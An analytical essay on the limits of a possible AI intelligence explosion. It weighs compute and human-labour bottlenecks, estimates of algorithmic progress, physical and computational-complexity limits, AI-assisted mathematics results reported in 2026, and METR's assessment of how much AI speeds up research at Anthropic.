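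Nobody has good measurements of how fast such tools improve. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better co-ordination software would show how much that size changes. He expects a large jump when machines take over from people, since new copies need no years of education, but a single jump wouldn't keep up with a workforce that kept growing.

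### The work that people still do

Even with unlimited compute, research could wait for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates how long the wait would be. In its model, AI research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share *α* of them, and *L* human researchers do the rest. Here *σ* measures how easily one research task can replace another. With *σ* below 1 and unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed:

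*L* ÷ (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, AI can do 90% of the tasks, and *σ* is 0.5. As in Eth and Davidson's example, the researchers all move to the remaining tasks, which here get ten times as much attention. Abundant AI work on the other tasks makes up for some of the shortage of human work, and at *σ* = 0.5 this multiplies the gain by ten again. The company can do at most 100 times as much research as before, or as much as 10,000 people. The next table shows the highest possible gain in other cases. The paper's preferred value of *σ* is 0.61.

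| Share of tasks that AI can do | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

These are ceilings, and a real company could be far below them. If the AI at the company in the example could do as much work as 1,000 people, the company would have the capacity of about 1,100 researchers, and the lack of compute would hold it back. With a hundred times as much AI labour, its capacity would rise to about 9,250 researchers, close to the ceiling of 10,000, and further gains would depend on automating more tasks.

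An explosion therefore requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough and the efficiency of running AI to rise quickly enough. To estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks, the paper uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The paper calculates from the spread of lengths among 96 test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Each doubling of total research effort would then raise the human ceiling about 11-fold, far more than the twofold rise needed for acceleration. The efficiency of running AI rises only about 2.1-fold with each doubling of effort, barely above the same threshold.

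The paper tests 200,000 combinations of values for its uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the cases, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%. The 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges are partly a matter of judgement. But the results suggest that the computing power needed to run AI researchers is a bigger obstacle than the work left for people.

I think that comparison is less reliable than the figures make it seem. The model assumes that AI masters tasks in order of length, but deciding whether a surprising result matters can take an expert five minutes and still be beyond a system that can complete day-long programming tasks. The model also leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of them would limit growth before computing power or remaining human work does.

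By Amdahl's law, progress can also stall when AI speeds up only one kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, each using half of the total computing. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, but improving the same process further could save at most another 0.5 units. The researchers expect such "growth spurts" because AI should help most where a program can quickly check the result, as when it reduces the computing a model needs to run, and a new network design is harder to check.

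This dilution may already be happening on a smaller scale. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and experiments also need compute.

### The physical ceiling

Physics limits how much computing a given supply of electricity can do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who estimated human memory) showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

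*k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, the minimum for one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip for training AI, draws up to 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 250 million times that minimum.

The real gap is smaller, because ordinary circuits erase many bits in a single operation. If they erase 250, the gap is about a million, which is also the improvement Davidson and colleagues allowed for from better chip technology. Conventional chips can't close the whole gap. Near Landauer's limit, random heat would keep flipping the bits, so a reliable chip has to use many times the minimum energy, and moving data along wires takes still more. In principle, a computer that never erased anything could avoid the limit,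 but AI companies don't train their models on such machines.

The brain shows that a large part of the gap can be closed. It runs on about 20 watts. If it does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the uncertain figure Eth and Davidson used, it uses about 1/35 as much energy per operation as the H100.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large computer can work together. During one cycle of a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second, light travels only 15 centimetres. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, where it takes 2.5 microseconds, or 5,000 of the chip's cycles, to cross a 500-metre building.

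That delay is still small compared with the time training takes. Suppose each training step takes five seconds and data has to cross the whole building 200 times, one after another. The signals then spend half a millisecond travelling, or one ten-thousandth of the step. Between data centres 3,000 kilometres apart, each crossing would take 15 milliseconds, and 200 crossings would add three seconds. A developer that ran out of power at one site could therefore spread a training run over several, but only by arranging the work so that the sites seldom had to wait for each other.

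## Whether better learning methods keep getting found

A developer that can't get more chips can still improve its models by finding training methods that use computation more efficiently. Forecasts of a software-driven intelligence explosion assume that researchers will keep finding such methods faster than the search gets harder.

### The compute needed to reach the same score

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If one model needed 10²⁴ operations and a model released a year later needs 2.5 × 10²³ for the same score, methods have become four times as efficient. A developer can then reach the same score with a quarter of the compute, or use the full amount to train a model that would have needed four times as much compute under the old methods.

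*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Such results depend on the target score, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. An easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because old models can soon reach it with extra compute. A hard target makes better methods seem responsible for nearly all the progress, because old models might have needed an absurd amount of compute to reach it.

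*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast learning methods for language models improve, which is threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. It models better methods as equivalent to giving a network more weights and more training text, and estimates the yearly increase that best fits published results. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since listed the weaknesses of such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His model assumed, falsely, that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, and a critic argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

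Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then separated methods from compute with this equation:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. At the average *k* of 0.168, each year's rise is worth e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute. But *k* could be estimated for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, and it varied from 0.12 to 0.20. The same rise in *b* is worth about 12 times as much compute if *k* is 0.12, and 4.4 times as much if *k* is 0.20. The full range of estimates runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement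 a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year. It tracks the least compute used to reach each of a dozen capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median level gave 16-fold and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold, but single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, so the high estimates did not depend on those models.

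A better reason for caution is that this estimate measures how fast others catch up after somebody reaches a new level. Followers know that the goal is possible, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which researchers call distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT could not have existed without the teacher, so this apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency was available only to a follower. The leading AI in an intelligence explosion would have no better model to copy. Recent models also tend to use more compute for reasoning before they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

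| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's overall guess, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

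A threefold gain each year compounds to 243-fold over five years, a sixfold gain to nearly 8,000-fold, and a tenfold gain to 100,000-fold. Several other estimates also fall near threefold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is a coincidence, because some concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

### Methods that work better on larger machines

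Ho finds his guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks have much the same design. Better training data probably explains part of the gain, and another part may come from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

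Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the threefold estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern network, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold, because some of their effects partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold.

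Gundlach and colleagues then compared two network designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. The newer one, the transformer, uses attention to look back at all the earlier text, and nearly all of today's language models are built on it. To reach the easier of two targets, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach the harder one it needed 29 times as much. When they extended the trend to larger training budgets, the gap was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and more than 1,000-fold at 2023 budgets.

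Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of increasing weights and data in equal proportion was the other method whose benefit grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, these two methods account for 88% of that gain.

So measured progress can continue when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year on a growing budget. Its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM of the same budget, even though its methods are the same as last year's.

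The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million weights and the fitted lines extend to compute several orders of magnitude greater. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for effects of this kind in historical data and judged them negligible, but that is not strong evidence against Gundlach and colleagues. Compute grew as methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate statistically in historical data. An experiment can change one and hold the other fixed.

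*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), which used a different test design, also found slow progress in small models. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small networks using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Methods and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, with data contributing more than methods. The researchers add that many improvements to methods matter because they stop very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs.

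### Harder ideas and the value of *r*

The record of drugs and computer chips suggests that new training methods will also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others (2020), who found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Progress on algorithms outside AI has slowed too. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), researchers discovered 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved 34% of those already known, and both figures fell in later decades. Some algorithms had already reached their theoretical best, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining ideas were all hard.

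Growth can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find, as long as the returns parameter *r* stays above 1. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates:

*r* = ln(yearly growth factor of software efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues set both factors at about 3, which makes *r* equal to 1, the dividing line. They base their figure for effort on staff numbers that grow two- to threefold a year and a chip stock that grows 3.3-fold. They don't know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI assistants. If effort only doubled each year, the same threefold gain in software would make *r* about 1.6.

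The last column of the next table assumes that half of the past gains, measured in doublings, needed ever larger training runs. It still assumes that effort triples each year.

| Software gain per year | *r* | *r* if half the gain needed growing training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6-fold | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.05 |

The lower values apply to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because it would lack the gains that came from running known methods on bigger machines. Forethought concedes that halving *r* for this reason could block an explosion, though it chose "half" as an illustration and did not measure it.

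The 88% found by Gundlach and colleagues does not necessarily mean that the true share is much larger than half, because a method that works best at scale still helps immediately on existing machines. By their figures, switching from the LSTM to the transformer gave about a 77-fold gain on a 2017 budget, and growing budgets then multiplied that gain by roughly 20. Measured in doublings, about four-tenths of the total gain came from larger machines, which is close to Forethought's half. This four-tenths estimate is as uncertain as the extrapolation behind it, and it covers only one invention.

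Researchers with a fixed stock of chips could therefore still benefit from another invention as good as the transformer. But they would have to find it first, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may look unimpressive in small tests, or even worse than the old one. Finding it may then require large experiments, which a developer short of chips would struggle to run.

Published estimates of *r* for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and they contain two errors. Ho says many of them assume threefold progress a year, which he now thinks is too slow, and this biases *r* downward. They also count gains from larger training runs as the result of research, which biases it upward. Weighing both, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, and he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%. Forethought gave 10–40% for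 a similar rise, so the two sides disagree less about this number than their conclusions suggest.

### Seventy-seven records in a speed contest

Most measurements of algorithmic progress compare finished models and can't show where each gain came from. A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun records the source of each gain. Contestants compete to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to a loss of 3.28 in the least time, all using eight H100 chips.

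METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by where the idea came from. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over that period, a 31-fold speed-up. The gains multiply, so the product of the three rows is roughly the total speed-up.

| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold | A ready-made library for attention |
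| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold | A pattern of connections from image networks |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | Muon, a new way of updating the weights |

Most of the progress was therefore catching up with what other people already knew. Training sped up more than sixfold a year overall, but inventions made in the contest contributed only about 1.3-fold a year on average.

METR rated most records as shallow or moderate changes, such as installing a newer library or adjusting a setting, and together these accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. But deep ideas kept appearing. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. Muon, from the third record, has since been used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so a method found on a tiny network can sometimes transfer.

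The official history credits four records to AI agents, each jointly with a person. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a mistake people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but recent human records were mostly similar, and four cases are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May 2026 agents cut training steps in a related contest from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% reduction that took about 10,000 runs.

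The published records leave out failed attempts. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports a later METR estimate that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. By then the total speed-up was 33-fold, which equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, or about 5,600 hours of work. That is nearly three years for one person. METR calls the 16-hour figure very uncertain.

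The contest also measures time, and a faster run doesn't always use fewer operations. Some records made the same chips calculate faster. METR cites estimates that, for models of this kind, the number of operations needed has fallen 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019.

### How much room is left

The human brain is the best evidence that much better learning methods are possible, because a child learns language from far fewer words than a large model needs. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given them better and more varied data. If he is right, recent progress is weak evidence that researchers know how to find better learning methods.

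Some parts of the training process have much less room for improvement. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody can improve code more than twofold if it already uses 50% of a chip's capacity. Other parts have no known limit. Training models to reason at length before they answer brought roughly a tenfold gain on some mathematics and science tests, according to an estimate Ho co-wrote, though such models cost more to run.

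Learning theory also sets limits, starting with the "no free lunch" theorems that Chollet cited. Suppose a program has learned from some labelled photographs and must label three new ones "yes" or "no". There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely whatever the program has seen, then every method, including random guessing, will get 1.5 labels right on average. The theorems therefore rule out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, and learning that makes no assumptions about the world.

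As Yudkowsky replied to Chollet, the theorems do not rule out a method that beats people at every task people care about, because the real world has patterns. They imply that a better method has to come from assumptions that fit those patterns better, and an AI researcher has to discover those assumptions.

Another limit is irreducible error, the *E* in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model's loss. In a text that records tosses of a fair coin, no method can get the average loss below 0.69 per toss, because past tosses carry no information about the next. Ordinary writing also has a minimum loss, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what comes next. A sentence that begins "My sister's name is", for example, could end in thousands of ways. A model therefore can't predict text perfectly from what precedes it, however much compute or data it gets.

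The floor on prediction error doesn't limit ability in the same way. A model that can't guess the sister's name may still prove a theorem or find a fault in a program, because it can work out the answers. The floor also depends on what the learner can see, and a model that had read the family's letters would easily guess the name.

Noise limits sample efficiency more directly. Measuring how often a nearly fair coin lands heads to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 tosses. A learner that already knows something about the coin needs fewer, but a cleverer analysis of the tosses alone can't supply the missing information. Likewise, if a drug helps only slightly more patients than a placebo does, even an ideal learner would need a trial with many patients to be sure that it works.

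## What hard problems and slow experiments do to a fast learner

Even a machine with the best possible learning method could only partly predict the world. Some problems would take too long to compute, and the machine would have to wait for many experiments, just as people do.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. Suppose errors double every *d* days. If *e* is the error at the start and *E* is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts this many days:

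horizon = *d* × log₂(*E* ÷ *e*)

For example, suppose forecasters know today's temperatures to within 0.1 °C, errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless when it is wrong by 6.4 °C. The error reaches that size after six doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would allow about ten more doublings, or 20 more days. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. To forecast the temperature on a particular day a year ahead, they would have to know today's temperatures to about 54 decimal places.

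Even these figures are too optimistic, because very small disturbances in the real atmosphere grow faster than large ones. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model and learn more from each measurement, but could not change how fast the atmosphere magnifies errors.

Many decisions don't need a long forecast. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next March, but a farmer can plan around the average rainfall. A pilot can't predict every gust, but can correct the plane's course after each one. A machine that measured and corrected a thousand times a second could control some systems even if it couldn't predict their behaviour an hour ahead.

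### Whether unpredictability makes intelligence less useful

Monica Anderson in 2010 and Neil Lawrence in 2016 used limits like these to argue against a rapid rise to superintelligence. As Sotala summarises their argument, the number of possible futures grows so fast that a planner needs exponentially more resources to evaluate them, and noise makes its models less reliable the further ahead it looks. Past a certain point, extra intelligence therefore brings little benefit.

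Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events. Its best participants, called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

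He also describes a professor who predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only three factors: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts could name only the first two and based their predictions mostly on ideology. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised, and he could have added the government's caution to his next model. People can follow only about three factors at a time in their heads, while computer models already handle thousands.

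The tournament is good evidence that most people forecast far less accurately than is possible. It is weaker evidence about how far a machine could surpass superforecasters, because they might already be near the limit of accuracy on some questions.

Yudkowsky argues that a better mind would need far fewer observations. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he imagines a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam. By the third frame, he says, it would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation. But confirming a theory is harder than thinking of it. The machine would need other observations to choose between Einstein's theory and Newton's, because their predictions for a falling apple differ by far less than a webcam can detect.

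A simpler example shows how many tests better thinking can save. Suppose one of 1,000 parts is faulty, and an engineer can test any group of parts together. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing half of them, then half of the group that contains the fault, and so on, takes at most ten. But no mind can be sure of finding the fault in nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases. Noisy results would raise the minimum. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore most plausible where people now choose their observations badly.

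### Searches that double with every element

Other problems are hard even when the solver has all the information. Suppose a company wants to fill a lorry with the most valuable set of items it can carry. Each item is either in or out, so every extra item doubles the number of possible loads. The table shows how long it takes to check them all.

| Items | A trillion loads a second | A thousand times as fast |
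|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 19 minutes | 1 second |
| 60 | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 70 | 37 years | 14 days |
| 100 | 40 billion years | 40 million years |

When each added item doubles the work of solving a problem, a thousand times as much computing power handles only about ten more items, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A computer a trillion times as fast could handle only about 40 more.

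But a program can find the best load much faster if every item weighs a whole number of kilograms. It works out the best load for a one-kilogram limit, then for two kilograms, and so on, reusing its earlier answers. With 100 items and a limit of 1,000 kilograms, this takes about 100,000 steps, whereas trying every combination would take 40 billion years. The company could also load items in order of value per kilogram, highest first, until the next one doesn't fit, and then compare that load with the single most valuable item. The better of the two is always worth at least half as much as the best possible load, provided each item fits on its own. So intelligence can achieve far more than raw speed when a problem has a shortcut.

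Some problems have no known fast method that always works. One is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed for the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of choices.

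On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so it does not settle whether P equals NP. A computer has checked a slightly weaker version of the result, which would still refute the hypothesis. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review, which had not reached a verdict by 7 November.

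If the disproof holds, AI will have removed a limit that most experts believed in, but with no practical benefit so far. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

A result on matrix multiplication, the basic operation of neural networks, could matter more for AI. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof that lowers the exponent, which describes how fast the work grows with matrix size, from about 2.37 to 9/4. Doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by eight with the ordinary method, but would multiply it by about 4.8 with an exponent of 9/4. However, the exponent leaves out constant factors, which made earlier record-setting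 methods too slow in practice.

AI can also make better use of old algorithms without changing how hard a problem is. In September, an Anthropic engineer and Claude factored a 270-digit number that had been an open challenge in cryptography. Bauschard explains that Claude adapted decades-old software to run on about 2,000 processors for ten days. This method still can't factor the much longer numbers that protect modern banking.

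### Experiments that take their own time

Faster computers speed up most experiments on AI models, but many experiments in other sciences would take just as long. Human cells that divide once a day take 20 days to multiply a millionfold. To find out whether a drug prevents relapses for five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person could do 50,000 years of thinking during the trial, but it wouldn't get the results any sooner. A government that wants to know how a new tax affects growth may also have to wait years, and has only one economy to try it on.

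Researchers can sometimes speed up the process they are studying. Suppose engineers want to know whether a plastic will last 30 years. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions go twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature, so at 50 °C above normal the plastic would age 32 times as fast and the test would take about 11 months. This works only if the heat doesn't cause other kinds of damage. Doctors can also get results sooner by measuring tumours after a few months instead of waiting to see how long patients live, but they first need evidence that shrinking the tumour helps patients live longer.

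In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests analysing such limits through the "marginal returns to intelligence". He asks how much more a field of work would achieve with extra intelligence and what would hold it back, much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker and the same land. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He rejects both the view that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

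Amodei predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone probably can't achieve this tenfold speed-up. If a ten-year project includes seven years of waiting for experiments, AI would have to cut the waiting to one year, even if its thinking took no time.

Some of that saving could come from running drug trials side by side, if there are enough patients, staff and money. When the design of each trial depends on the results of the last, better judgement can still reduce the number of rounds. Amodei expects AI to take on this larger role, doing everything a biologist does, from analysing data to directing people in the laboratory.

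*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar estimate for technology as a whole, a century of progress in a decade. Both estimates are judgements about AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, and if they write a proof in a language such as Lean, a small program called a kernel can check that every step follows from the ones before. AI produced many results in mathematics in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* traces them from May to November. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a well-known problem about distances between points, and in the autumn it released 706 results at once.

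On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean long. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics) certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they first made sure that it proved the right thing, using two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof itself.

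One of those programs took less than 28 minutes to check the proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). During a five-year drug trial, the program could check about 95,000 proofs of that length. AI developers can therefore give a model far more feedback on its mathematics than on its ideas for drugs.

Other major results have been through different amounts of checking:

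| Result | Announced in 2026 | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit distance problem | May | Outside mathematicians worked through the proof and improved it |
| Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow | 8 September | The proof passed in Lean, but the written paper doesn't match the code |
| Matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 | October | Independent mathematicians wrote up the argument and extended it |
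| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | A weaker version passed in Lean, and expert review was pending on 7 November |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics | 26 October | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the Lean version on 10 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November |

Bauschard adds that by 28 November no outside expert had checked any of six papers Google's AI agents had posted in one day.

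A Lean check guarantees only the statement written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means what the paper's title claims, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. In the Navier–Stokes case, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper contain different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem.

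People may take much longer to understand these proofs than computers take to check them. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. This slows mathematicians who want to use its ideas, but an AI developer can train a new model on a checked proof straight away.

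Fast checking doesn't make every mathematical problem easy. The Yang–Mills proof built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. More labour was enough for that part, but the other half of the problem, the "mass gap", has no such groundwork, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

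Laboratory biology had no comparable run of AI results in 2026, partly because experiments take time. If an AI had proposed an excellent drug on 1 January, a five-year trial could not have finished before 2031, so we can infer little about how good its ideas are from one year without such results.

AI may also be less skilled at biology. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. Laboratories could test this by running short experiments on proposals from AI and from human experts, without telling staff which were which. If the AI's proposals worked much more often, waiting for experiments would probably be the main obstacle. If they worked no more often, faster experiments would help human biologists as much as they helped AI.

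## How strong the feedback loop is so far

AI companies should be among the first to notice if AI speeds up research, because they can test a new training method without waiting for cells to divide or patients to relapse. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, access to its internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up research.

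### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team studied test scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the assessment team was not unanimous.

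The public part of the evidence is a single index, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affect this result. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out a single step up at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, which he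 says someone who saw only the public models could still argue for.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

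METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" therefore depends heavily on other evidence, most of which the public can't see.

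### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster by using more computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. It guesses that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI.

That share is a share of the increase in pace, not of the total pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and other causes supplied 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

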